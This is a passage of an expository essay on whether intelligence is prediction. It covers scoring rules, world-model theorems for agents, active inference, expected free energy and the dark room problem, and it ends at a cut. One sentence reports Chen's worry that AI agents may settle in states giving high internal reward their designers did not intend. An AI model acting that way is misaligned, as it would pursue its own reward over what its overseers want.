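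The correlation is good evidence that compression tracks ability among language models, but weaker evidence about what intelligence is. Developers who use more data and computing power probably improve both compression and benchmark scores, and most of the benchmark questions are also text. A test of text compression would miss whatever intelligence a crow has, because a crow cannot predict English text.

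### When a worse forecaster makes the better decision

Chen objects that a forecast does nothing by itself. If two people predict rain and only one takes an umbrella, they are equally intelligent by a definition that counts only prediction.

Even if an intelligent agent also uses its forecasts to make decisions, a better forecast can lead to a worse decision. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.6, and an agent incurs a loss of 1 if it acts and the event doesn't happen, or if it doesn't act and the event does. The agent should then act if it gives the event a probability above 0.5. A forecast of 0.49 is more accurate than a forecast of 0.9, but it leads the agent not to act, which has an expected loss of 0.6 instead of 0.4.

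| Forecast | Expected log loss (nats) | Decision | Expected loss from the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.70 | Do not act | 0.6 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | Act | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 1.85 | Act | 0.4 |

As in the two-doors example, the overconfident forecaster decides as well as one who knows the true probability. The forecaster who says 0.49 makes the wrong decision, despite being nearly as accurate as possible by log loss. The decision depends only on whether the forecast is above or below 0.5, whereas log loss depends on the exact number.

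The overconfident forecaster does badly if the losses change. If the loss is 9 for acting needlessly and still 1 for failing to act, the agent should act only if the probability is above 0.9. The forecast of 0.99 then leads it to act, with an expected loss of 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, while the forecast of 0.49 leads it not to act, with an expected loss of 0.6.

Suppose the two forecasters face many decisions, in which a needless action brings a loss of c and a missed one a loss of 1 − c. An agent should then act if the probability is above c, and a wrong forecast leads to a mistake only if c lies between the forecast and the true probability. If c is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the average extra loss is half the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability. This is about 0.006 for the forecast of 0.49 and 0.076 for the forecast of 0.99, more than 12 times as much.

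Squared distance is a proper scoring rule that measures how well a forecaster would do over decisions with many different stakes. An agent can do well with poor probabilities if it faces only one kind of decision, but it needs better ones if it faces many kinds. This suggests that accurate prediction matters more for general intelligence than for any one skill.

### Does acting well require a model of the world?

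The converse question is whether an agent can act well without being able to predict. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently by perceiving and acting, without an internal model of the world. Conant and Ashby's 1970 good regulator theorem seems to contradict him, since its usual summary is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

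*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the older theorem proves much less. It shows that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the entropy of its environment must follow a deterministic policy. A device that takes the same action in every state has such a policy, but hardly anyone would call that a model.

Richens and colleagues proved a clearer result about world models, which they define as estimates of the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. They also assume that every state is reachable from every other and that the agent can always observe its current state.

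The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. Its policy is deterministic. For every goal up to a certain length, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, where δ is a fixed failure rate.

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose a lever opens a hatch with an unknown probability, p. An examiner asks the agent either to press a red button and then aim for at most 2 openings in 10 pulls, or to press a blue button and aim for more than 2. If p is 0.3, the chance of at most 2 openings is about 0.38, so a good agent presses blue. If the examiner raises the threshold from 2 to 3, the chance of staying within it rises to about 0.65, so the agent presses red. The examiner can then estimate p as 3/10, because the agent switched at 3. Repeating this for every state and action recovers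 the whole environment from the agent's policy.

The error in the estimate of p is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the greatest number of subgoals in a sequence. With p = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.068. Goals about 100 times as long reduce the limit to a tenth of that. But if p is 0.001, the limit for n = 101 is about 0.005, which is larger than p itself. The agent may know almost nothing about rare events, although a rare accident can matter a great deal to its expected loss.

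The theorem doesn't cover agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove separately that even an optimal agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities, because it has to know which action is best but not how good that action is. If the left lever is more likely than the right one to open the hatch, the agent pulls the left lever whether it works 30% of the time or 90%. Brooks could therefore be right about agents with immediate goals.

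Richens and colleagues also tested agents that broke their theorem's assumptions. They trained the agents on random experience in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The researchers could still recover the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

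The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. The agent need not use that information to plan, and Richens and colleagues make no claim about what the agent knows in a deeper sense. Such a world model may also lack causal knowledge. If a lamp and a buzzer always come on together, an agent can plan without knowing which one triggers the other, but it may fail after someone cuts the wire between them. Earlier work by Richens and Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to many such changes must have learned an approximate causal model.

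### How far the theorem extends

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that the failure rate is below 1/2. The condition is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons would always have at least half of the best chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing.

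Cifuentes also covered agents that cannot see the true state. Even a blind agent that is good at these goals must reveal the environment's probabilities. It only has to choose the right button at the start. It can then wander at random until it has pulled the lever often enough, because the goals have no deadline, and it may achieve its goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals concern what the agent observes, and that it might fail if delay counted against the agent. A definition based on expected loss would often have to penalise delay, as in the example of the sign.

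Two other works relax different assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes only that an agent does well on average over a family of tasks, and proves that its internal state must then be predictive. But those tasks are bets on what will follow an action, so they already come close to testing prediction. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that aren't told which task they face. An examiner can't probe such an agent by giving it different goals, so any model of the world has to be in the agent's memory of what has happened to it.

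An agent does not need an equally good model of everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that if a suboptimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the goal and the current state, no upper limit below 1 on its failure rate holds for goals of every length. Small weaknesses accumulate, so an agent with 99% of the best chance of completing each step has only about 37% of the best chance of completing 100 steps in a row.

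Lu and colleagues therefore check an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. A shopping agent may need an accurate model of the checkout page but can be completely wrong about pages it never uses. Their method confirms that the agent's choices match the true probability of a transition, so the examiner has to know that probability in advance.

### Accurate predictors that miss the underlying structure

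If agents with varied, long-term goals must contain a world model, one might expect accurate predictors to contain one too. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for anything from video generators to learned simulators. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean a rule that assigns each input to an underlying state, such as the positions, speeds and masses of the planets.

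Vafa and colleagues take their main example from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict the paths of planets from geometric patterns. Isaac Newton later explained those paths with laws of force and motion that also applied to many other problems. The researchers asked whether a neural network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's laws.

Researchers trained a neural network on simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict orbits accurately, even in systems it had not seen. They then gave it a little more training to predict the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A system that had learned Newton's laws should have predicted these forces well, but the network's predictions were poor. When the researchers looked for a formula that fitted them, they found a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the sample of solar systems.

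Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness with the board game Othello. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so a system that understands the game should treat those orders alike when it learns a new task about the board, and should usually distinguish between different boards. The researchers trained networks on many small artificial tasks of this kind and found that their answers depended more on which moves were legal next than on the board itself. Two boards with the same legal moves require the same forecast of the next move, so telling them apart would do little to reduce the training loss.

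These networks had learned from narrow data, so the results are poor evidence about what large general-purpose models know. But they show that accurate prediction on one task does not guarantee knowledge of what produces the data. This is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because the networks did not have to pursue a wide range of goals. Networks that came closer to the true structure also did better on new tasks that depended on it.

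### Chen's Extended Predictive Hypothesis

Chen answers the umbrella problem by defining intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". He calls this the Extended Predictive Hypothesis. The benefit has to come from the prediction, which excludes both weather-forecasting systems and people who profit by luck.

Chen divides prediction into two kinds. Spontaneous prediction needs no outside trigger and includes planning and forming hypotheses. Reactive prediction is the fast recognition of a pattern, as when someone jumps out of the way of a truck. He calls the ability to benefit "gainability", which consists of thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be. In one example, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves olive presses cheaply and makes a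 fortune by renting them out. The second person made the same forecast but thought of a better action.

Chen suggests testing both abilities in a simulated world where a person or a robot does the laundry. The examiner asks when to hang out the clothes and when to bring them in, then measures how wet they are at the end.

The hypothesis fits ordinary use better than prediction alone, though Chen accepts that it is less simple. He does not solve the problem of how to combine the two abilities into one ranking. If one robot forecasts the weather better and another ends up with drier clothes, the definition does not determine which is more intelligent. Chen says that someone with poor predictions but many ideas for action can still be highly intelligent, so accuracy does not always take priority. Using a single loss for wet clothes would settle the ranking, but forecasts would then matter only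 through their effect on the laundry.

Chen concludes that current AI agents are not intelligent, because they lack spontaneous prediction or gainability. This is doubtful by his own criteria. An agent that plans a program, runs it and revises the plan after an error is doing much of what he describes as spontaneous prediction. He also allows that a person who acts for the good of their family can act intelligently without benefiting personally. An agent that acts for its user seems to qualify in the same way.

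### Prediction as a means of control

Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, connect prediction and benefit through the body. They describe intelligent behaviour as adaptive control, in which an organism uses predictions to prepare for action and keep itself in a state where it can survive. Their starting point is predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the error. It can do so by revising the prediction or by changing the world. On this view, a normal body temperature works like a prediction, and a cold animal shivers until the prediction comes true. (A related theory, active inference, replaces prediction error with a quantity called variational free energy.)

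*Intelligent Behaviour as Adaptive Control Guided by Accurate Prediction* sets out the same view more briefly and divides accuracy into trueness and precision. "It will rain this year" is probably true but too imprecise to help anyone decide when to go out. An organism also has to apply what it has learned in new places, a process that Poth and colleagues call re-concretisation. A crow that hides its food under leaves in a forest, for instance, has to work out a different way to apply the general idea of hiding food on a riverbank.

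Poth and colleagues think that current AI systems are bad at this because they learn from fixed data and get no feedback from a body. The shorter paper describes an image classifier called AlexNet that relied partly on blurred backgrounds to decide whether a photograph contained an animal. This is a real weakness, and it resembles what Vafa and colleagues found. Another of the paper's examples is out of date. It presents the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles, as a task that suits biological agents better than language models. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the AI model of that name had scored 97.5% on the original version. This result shows that a system without a body can apply abstract patterns in new cases, although it does not show that the system could cope on a riverbank.

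The word "accurate" raises a more general difficulty. On Poth and colleagues' view, the accuracy of a prediction depends on its usefulness for action. In the example of the two forecasters, the forecast of 0.99 was more useful than the forecast of 0.49, though it was much further from the truth. If accuracy means usefulness, then accurate prediction is the same thing as success in action and can't explain it. If accuracy means closeness to the truth, a more accurate prediction can be less useful, and the definition needs a separate loss for what happens to the organism.

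### Goertzel's doubt about very advanced minds

All these proposals assume that prediction or reward remains important however intelligent a system becomes. *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?* (Goertzel, 2012) questions this assumption. Goertzel accepts that intelligence, prediction and reward are closely related in humans and animals. But he suggests that a mind far beyond ours might not experience time as a line from past to future, so prediction might matter less to it. Pursuing reward might also be a habit of early minds that live with scarcity.

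Goertzel called these thoughts speculative, and he did not say what would replace prediction. However a mind experiences time, if it acts on the world, its actions have results, and it would be at a disadvantage if it could not anticipate them. His doubt is a reason to be careful about calling the definition universal, but it is not much evidence against the definition.

Matt Mahoney, who had earlier proposed the text-compression tests, added a more concrete objection, which Goertzel quotes. Mahoney thought that evolution, humanity and the internet already exceed the human brain in knowledge and computing power. He did not think that prediction explains their intelligence, or that any of them except perhaps evolution can be modelled as a reinforcement learner. The internet is a weak example, because it is unclear whether it has goals. Evolution is a better example, because natural selection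 produced eyes and wings without forecasting anything, by keeping the variations that worked. Anyone who considers evolution intelligent therefore has to drop "predictive" from the proposed definition.

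## How does active inference describe intelligent behaviour?

The neuroscientist Karl Friston describes perception, action, learning and natural selection as ways of minimising one quantity, free energy, even though natural selection doesn't involve forecasting. His free energy principle concerns any system that persists, while active inference is a more specific theory of how agents perceive and act. People often use the two names interchangeably, but evidence for active inference is not evidence for the free energy principle, and someone can accept either without the other.

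### A principle about systems and a theory about agents

A living body stays within a small share of the states it could be in. For example, a person's temperature stays close to 37 °C. *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control* (2020) describes the principle that a system persists by keeping the states it occupies within a low-entropy distribution. Entropy is average surprise, in the sense of log loss, so a system that persists must mostly avoid surprising states. The principle also assumes a boundary between the system and its surroundings, called a Markov blanket. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the surroundings affect the system, and active states, through which the system affects its surroundings.

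Active inference adds claims about what happens inside the boundary. The agent has a generative model, a probability model of hidden states and the observations they produce. It uses this model to form beliefs by approximate Bayesian reasoning, and it chooses actions by a related calculation. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) traces the theory partly to predictive coding, the hypothesis that layers of the brain exchange predictions and errors. In 2003, theorists showed that approximate inference with free energy produces the same error terms as predictive coding. Someone could accept that bodies stay within narrow limits and still doubt that brains calculate anything like this.

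### Variational free energy

Suppose the sign at the two doors is correct 90% of the time, and the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 for each door. The sign points left. In the agent's model, either the food is on the left and the sign is correct, with a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, or the food is on the right and the sign is wrong, with a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. These add up to 0.5, so the surprise of seeing the sign point left is −ln 0.5, or 0.693 nats. Dividing each probability by 0.5 gives the true posterior, so the agent should now have a belief of 0.9 for the left door and 0.1 for the right.

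The sum was easy because there were only two hidden states. With 300 hidden facts, each of which could be true or false, the agent would have to add up more than 10⁹⁰ terms. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston and his co-authors argued in 2009 that real agents therefore cannot calculate surprise, but can calculate a quantity that is never smaller. This is variational free energy. For a belief q,

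free energy = the average, weighted by q, of ln [q(state) ÷ probability of that state together with the observation].

The probability of a state together with the observation is the posterior probability of the state multiplied by the probability of the observation. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, which gives

free energy = KL divergence of q from the true posterior + surprise.

The KL divergence is zero when q is the true posterior and positive otherwise. An agent that lowers its free energy by adjusting q therefore brings its belief closer to the true posterior without ever calculating it, using only that belief and its model.

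If the agent assigns the doors probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the ratios in the first formula are 0.9 ÷ 0.45 and 0.1 ÷ 0.05. Both equal 2, so the free energy is ln 2 = 0.693, the same as the surprise. If the agent ignores the sign and stays at 0.5 for each door, the free energy is 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.45) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.05), or about 1.204. The extra 0.511 is the KL divergence.

Free energy also equals complexity plus inaccuracy. Complexity is how far the belief has moved from the prior, and inaccuracy is how badly the believed states explain the observation.

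| Belief that food is left | Complexity | Inaccuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.204 | 1.204 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| 0.99 | 0.637 | 0.127 | 0.764 |

An agent that jumps to near certainty explains the sign better, but it has changed its mind more than a 90% reliable sign justifies.

None of these beliefs changes the surprise itself, because the sign has already pointed left. The agent has to act to make its future observations less surprising, and how it acts depends on what it counts as surprising.

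### How wants become probabilities

In active inference, an agent's preference distribution gives high probability to the observations the agent wants and low probability to those it wants to avoid. If there are finitely many outcomes, we can build a preference distribution from any loss function by making each outcome's probability proportional to exp(−loss).

Finding food has a loss of 0 and finding none has a loss of 1, so the two weights are exp(0) = 1 and exp(−1) = 0.368. Dividing by their total, 1.368, gives preferred probabilities of 0.731 for food and 0.269 for no food. The surprise of each outcome, measured against these preferences, is 0.313 for food and 1.313 for no food. Each figure is the original loss plus 0.313, which is the logarithm of 1.368. In general,

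cross-entropy to the preferences = expected loss + a constant.

Opening a door at once has an expected loss of 0.5 and a cross-entropy of 0.813. Following the 90% sign, if reading it adds no loss, has an expected loss of 0.1 and a cross-entropy of 0.413. Cross-entropy exceeds expected loss by the same constant, 0.313, for every policy, so the policy with the lowest expected loss also has the lowest average surprise. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) uses the same conversion when it treats the logarithm of a preferred probability as a reward.

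The alignment researcher John Wentworth reached this result from information theory in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021). He imagined a code that gives short descriptions to worlds with a finished house and long ones to worlds with piles of lumber, so building the house shortens the description of the world. He proved that we can describe any expected utility maximiser in this way. The code gives each world a probability proportional to exp(α × utility), where α is any positive number. With α = 1, the code for "no food" is 1 nat (about 1.44 bits) longer than the code for "food".

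Maximising utility is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy, which is the sum of entropy and KL divergence, so it means making the world more predictable and more like a particular model. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* ends with the guess that Friston had probably already made this argument.

In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo asked what happens if utility has no upper limit, as when one more paperclip is always better. The weights then add up to infinity, so dividing by their total does not give probabilities. Wentworth replied that one can skip this division and compare only the differences between code lengths, which stay finite. localdeity objected that an agent might dislike only a quarter of all possible worlds, and ruling those out shortens a 100-bit description to about 99.6 bits, however much the agent cares. This is true of a code that treats all worlds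 alike, but Wentworth's code depends on the agent's preferences, and we can make the disliked worlds' descriptions as long as we like by choosing α. The number of bits saved then also depends on α, and we can learn nothing from it about how intelligent the agent is.

### Expected free energy

Active inference scores plans by their expected free energy, which is the cross-entropy relative to the agent's preferences minus the information the agent expects to gain about hidden states. Lower scores are better, so subtracting the expected information gain makes agents curious.

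Suppose the agent cannot open a door and can only look at the 90% sign or at a blank wall. Looking at the sign adds a loss of 0.1. The agent will see the sign pointing left, the sign pointing right, or the wall, and its preferred probabilities for these are 0.322, 0.322 and 0.356. Looking at the sign reduces its uncertainty about the food from 0.693 to 0.325 whichever way the sign points, an information gain of 0.368. Looking at the wall gives no information.

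The expected free energy is also the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk is the KL divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent would still be about the observation if it knew the hidden state. For example, if a sign points to the food 90% of the time, an agent that knew where the food was still could not be sure which way the sign would point.

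| Quantity (nats) | Look at the sign | Look at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy to preferences | 1.133 | 1.033 |
| Information gain | 0.368 | 0 |
| Expected free energy (cross-entropy − information gain) | 0.765 | 1.033 |
| Risk | 0.440 | 1.033 |
| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0 |
| Expected free energy (risk + ambiguity) | 0.765 | 1.033 |

The two calculations agree because the cross-entropy is the risk plus the entropy of the observations, and the information gain is this entropy minus the ambiguity. When we subtract the information gain from the cross-entropy, the entropy cancels and leaves risk plus ambiguity. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) gives the proof for sequences of observations.

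The agent prefers to look at the sign, although it has no door to open afterwards. An agent that minimised only its expected loss would look at the wall. The active inference agent would accept a loss of up to 0.368 for information it may never use. In the usual version, the agent chooses plans at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−expected free energy), so here it would look at the sign about 57% of the time. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* includes a further term for what an agent learns about the parameters of its model, such as how reliable the sign is.

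The scale of the losses now affects behaviour. If we multiply every loss by 10, looking at the sign adds a loss of 1, which is more than the information is worth, so the agent looks at the wall. In active inference, someone therefore has to decide how much loss a nat of information is worth. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not determine this, because they do not fix the unit of utility.

### Where the information gain comes from

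Supporters usually justify expected free energy by arguing that agents minimise free energy, so they must also expect to minimise it in the future. Since agents do not know their future observations, the argument goes, they have to minimise its expected value. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) showed that this argument does not lead to expected free energy.

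Millidge and colleagues took the formula for variational free energy, put the agent's preferences into the model, and averaged over the observations the agent predicts, which gave a quantity they called the free energy of the future. If the agent's inference is exact, this equals the cross-entropy to the preferences, so it is 1.133 for the sign and 1.033 for the wall, and an agent that minimises it looks at the wall. Theorists have to subtract the information gain as a separate step to get expected free energy. Millidge and colleagues conclude that expected free energy rewards curiosity because of how theorists defined it, and that minimising free energy in the future does not require an agent to explore.

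They also claim that an agent minimising the free energy of the future would explore as little as possible. When they split the formula into accuracy and complexity, it penalises any expected change of belief. I think this claim is too strong for the version used here, in which preferences apply only to observations. Gaining information then improves the accuracy term by exactly as much as it worsens the complexity term, so the agent is indifferent to information. It avoids the sign only because looking at it adds a loss.

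Researchers also disagree about how expected free energy relates to surprise. Variational free energy is never lower than surprise, so an agent can reduce its surprise by lowering free energy. Millidge and colleagues point out that expected free energy is normally lower than expected surprise, as in the example of 0.765 and 1.133. An agent can lower expected free energy by gaining information without making its observations any closer to what it wants. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), Friston instead states that expected free energy is an upper bound on surprise. His result concerns the surprise of the system's own future internal and active states, whereas Millidge and colleagues measure how surprising observations are given the agent's preferences. Both results may be correct, but Friston's does not show that a curious agent gets more of the observations it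 wants.

Millidge and colleagues propose an alternative, the free energy of the expected future, which is the KL divergence between what the agent predicts and what it wants. In the example, it equals the risk alone, 0.440 for the sign and 1.033 for the wall, so the agent still looks at the sign. This quantity also becomes ordinary variational free energy once the observation arrives, so an agent could perceive and plan with a single formula. Millidge and colleagues object to the claim that the free energy principle requires expected free energy, but not to using it in models.

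Curiosity is an extra assumption in active inference, like the bonus for exploring that engineers add to a reinforcement learning agent. The engineers admit that they are adding an assumption, but supporters of active inference have presented curiosity as a consequence of avoiding surprise. Having to assume it separately weakens one of the theory's main attractions.

### Four formulas that do not all agree

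People who accept expected free energy do not all define it the same way. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) identifies four formulas in the literature and examines whether any one of them implies the others. Two are in the table above. The third measures risk over hidden states instead of observations, and the fourth combines the entropy of the states with an "expected energy".

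Expected free energy can differ greatly depending on whether risk is calculated over states or observations. Suppose an agent can be in a kitchen, where it smells food 60% of the time, or a hall, where it smells food 40% of the time. It wants to be in each room half of the time, and therefore to smell food half of the time. If it plans to stay in the kitchen, its risk over states is 0.693. Its risk over observations is only 0.020, because a 60% chance of smelling food is close to the 50% it wants. The ambiguity is the same in both calculations, so the two versions of expected free energy differ by 0.673.

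Suppose instead that the agent wants to smell food 80% of the time. It cannot achieve this however it divides its time between the rooms, because even the kitchen provides the smell only 60% of the time. In the same numerical example, Champion and colleagues solve for the matching preferences over states and get probabilities of 2 for one state and −1 for the other, which is impossible. Only preferences for smelling food between 40% and 60% of the time can be expressed as preferences over rooms. The problem does not arise if each observation identifies the state exactly.

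Champion and colleagues show that defining expected free energy as risk over observations plus ambiguity recovers all four formulas, two of them as upper bounds. However, nobody has derived this definition from first principles, and the restriction on preferences applies if the agent has preferences over both states and observations. Using risk over states instead has a published justification, but only two of the formulas follow.

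According to Champion and colleagues, Friston et al.'s *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) shows that all the formulas agree when there is almost no randomness in how states produce observations. But under that condition there is also hardly any ambiguity, so agents have little reason to look for a reliable sign. The formulas can disagree when observations are unreliable, which is when agents need the theory most.

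Champion and colleagues stress that programs using any one of the formulas can still plan well. The choice of formula matters for a definition, though, because "intelligence is whatever minimises expected free energy" could mean different things under different formulas, and two formulas could rank the same two plans in opposite orders.

### The dark room

One objection to active inference is that if agents avoid surprise, they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing unexpected would happen. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a recent book in which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeats this objection. He thinks that because such a room has little appeal, perception and action must be for something more than reducing surprise.

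*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the agent's model. An animal whose model leads it to expect food, light and company will find a dark room surprising and leave. Some cave animals live in the dark because evolution has given them bodies and expectations that suit it.

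Suppose an animal's preference distribution assigns a probability of 0.9 to finding food on a given day and 0.1 to finding none. The animal never finds food if it stays in the dark room, but it finds food on 80% of days if it goes out.

| | Entropy of what the animal observes | Average surprise measured against its preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dark room | 0 | 2.303 |
| Go out | 0.500 | 0.545 |

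The dark room is perfectly predictable, so it has the lowest entropy. But an animal that stays there goes without food, which is very surprising by its own standard, so it leaves. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* makes the same distinction and calls the dark room problem a misapprehension about the word "surprise".

When the psychologists Sun and Firestone revived the objection, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) replied in *Curious Inferences* that agents which minimise expected free energy act to satisfy their curiosity, which leads them out of dark rooms. This reply has the same problem that Millidge and colleagues had found, since the curiosity comes from a term that theorists added. It also works only until an animal has learned everything its model allows it to learn about the world outside. After that, only the animal's preferences can keep it out of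 the room.

According to *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, an agent with no preferences needs only accurate beliefs to minimise free energy. Preferences make it also seek the observations typical of its way of life, which is why a person leaves a dark room that a bat might stay in.

### Is the preference distribution a loss function?

The reply about preferences works by giving the animal a loss function. Taking minus the logarithm of each preferred probability gives a loss of 0.105 for a day with food and 2.303 for a day without. The animal leaves the dark room because staying there has a high expected loss. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* accepts the general point that one can restate any scheme that optimises an objective as minimising surprise, by making the best outcomes the agent's preferences.

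Like Wald's theory, active inference can rank plans only after someone has supplied the preferences. The designer of an artificial agent can write them down, but may get them wrong. Chen applies the dark room problem to AI agents, which may settle in whatever state gives them a high internal reward, even if their designers didn't want it.

Friston says that evolution supplies animals' preferences. He argues that in any environment, one model has the lowest average free energy, and natural selection favours it. The philosopher Andy Clark objects in the dialogue that many species share a wood and each is adapted to it in its own way, so he doubts that the principle determines a single best one. Friston replies that one could at least rank woodland animals by the average surprise of their sensory states, if one could measure it.

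Chris Thornton, the information theorist, is more critical. He imagines four camera robots at a football match that all minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. A pink blob appears in the corner of the image. One robot expects images to be made up of blobs, so it does nothing. Another expects fine textures, so it wanders off until it settles in front of a tartan flag. A third knows about football, recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees. Knowing that the robots minimise surprise isn't enough to predict what they will do, because we also need to know their models. Clark answers that if only some robots survived and reproduced, selection would limit which models they could have.

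Clark is right about this, but selection only explains how an animal came to have its particular loss function. An examiner still needs to know that function to judge the animal's intelligence.

A supporter could infer a system's preferences from what it usually does, instead of specifying them separately. This fits the principle's account of persisting systems, which treats the states a system often occupies as the ones that attract it. But suppose an animal finds food on only one day in ten during a long famine. If its preferences are whatever it usually observes, it prefers hunger. To say that it still wants food, we have to specify its preferences separately from what it usually observes, which means giving it a loss function again. The rock would also meet the definition again, because a rock that seldom moves would prefer to stay still.

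In the dialogue, Friston accepts part of this charge. He calls it a tautology that "agents that frequent unsurprising states are in those states frequently". He thinks the principle's real content is its explanation of how agents manage this when they cannot calculate surprise. They have to keep a bound on surprise low instead, which requires them to infer what causes their sensations. This is a claim about perception, and it could be true whatever the animal wants. As an account of what the animal wants, though, active inference restates expected loss in terms of probability and adds curiosity.

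### Can anyone test it?

Critics often complain that no observation could count against the free energy principle, because whether an animal explores or hides, the principle can say it expected to do so. *The Problems with Prediction* includes this worry about empirical content in the dark room problem, along with the questions of which environment an animal's actions should lead it to and why it explores.

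The usual reply is that the principle is untestable but that this is not a fault. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) explains that a principle, in this sense, is a set of consistent statements within a mathematical system, so no experiment can refute it. A theory connects such statements to observations, and it fails if its predictions are wrong. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* reports that Friston regards the principle as a mathematical construct, for which falsifiability is not a clear goal. The same paper considers active inference falsifiable and says that researchers have recently tried to distinguish it from rival theories, although some critics think its predictions are too similar to those of its rivals.

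Friston compares the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, which does not by itself give the path of a planet. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) agrees that nobody can test the free energy principle but rejects the comparison, because the principle of least action is a claim about the world that could be false. It suggests Noether's theorem as a closer match. The theorem is a proof that each symmetry of a physical system corresponds to a conserved quantity, but experiments are needed to show which symmetries a real system has. Similarly, the free energy principle relates two mathematical descriptions of a system with a Markov blanket, but evidence is needed to show that a brain fits either of them.

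This defence is reasonable, but if the principle is true of every persisting system with the right kind of boundary, we cannot use it to identify which of those systems are intelligent. Only a particular active inference model, with its preferences and generative model fixed in advance, makes predictions that could be wrong.

An experimenter could test whether an animal minimises expected loss or expected free energy by letting it give up a little food to see a sign about something that never affects its food supply. If the animal minimises only expected loss, the loss depends only on food, and the animal knows that the sign is useless, it should give up nothing. If it minimises expected free energy, it should give up some food until it has nothing left to learn from the sign. A modeller who had to revise the animal's assumed preferences after seeing the result would have explained its choice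 without predicting it.

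## Are active inference and reinforcement learning minimising the same thing?

If an animal's losses depend only on food, it is not minimising expected loss when it gives up food to read a useless sign. Expected loss is linear in the state-action distribution, but expected free energy adds an entropy or information term that need not be linear. Whether this extra term changes an agent's behaviour depends on the strength of its preferences and the version of expected free energy it uses.

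### An agent that does best by mixing

Suppose an agent can have soup or bread, always gets what it chooses, and can see what it got. Its preference distribution gives soup a probability of 0.8 and bread 0.2. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of each probability, which is 0.223 for soup and 1.609 for bread.

The ambiguity is zero here, so the expected free energy equals the risk (the KL divergence in the table), which is the expected loss minus the entropy of the outcomes.

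| Policy | Expected loss | Entropy of outcomes | KL divergence from preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always soup | 0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |
| Soup 80% of the time, bread 20% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Soup 50% of the time, bread 50% | 0.916 | 0.693 | 0.223 |
| Always bread | 1.609 | 0 | 1.609 |

Suppose the preferences assign probability 0.8 to soup and 0.2 to bread. An agent that minimises expected loss treats these numbers as a measure of how much better soup is than bread, so it always has soup. An agent that minimises the KL divergence treats them as how often it wants each, so it has bread a fifth of the time. It also finds tossing a fair coin between soup and bread exactly as good as always having soup.

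Minimising the KL divergence breaks the independence axiom. The agent prefers soup to bread, so the axiom requires it to prefer certain soup to a gamble with an 80% chance of soup and a 20% chance of bread. It prefers the gamble, which has a divergence of 0, compared with 0.223 for certain soup. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* applies the axiom only to randomness in the environment, but that would not remove the violation here, because the agent would like the gamble just as much if a cook drew lots to decide its meal.

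### The proof that the problem is convex

*Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf, July 2026) showed how this extends to decisions over many steps. The proof assumes that the agent's model of the world stays fixed while the agent plans and that its policy can respond to its current state.

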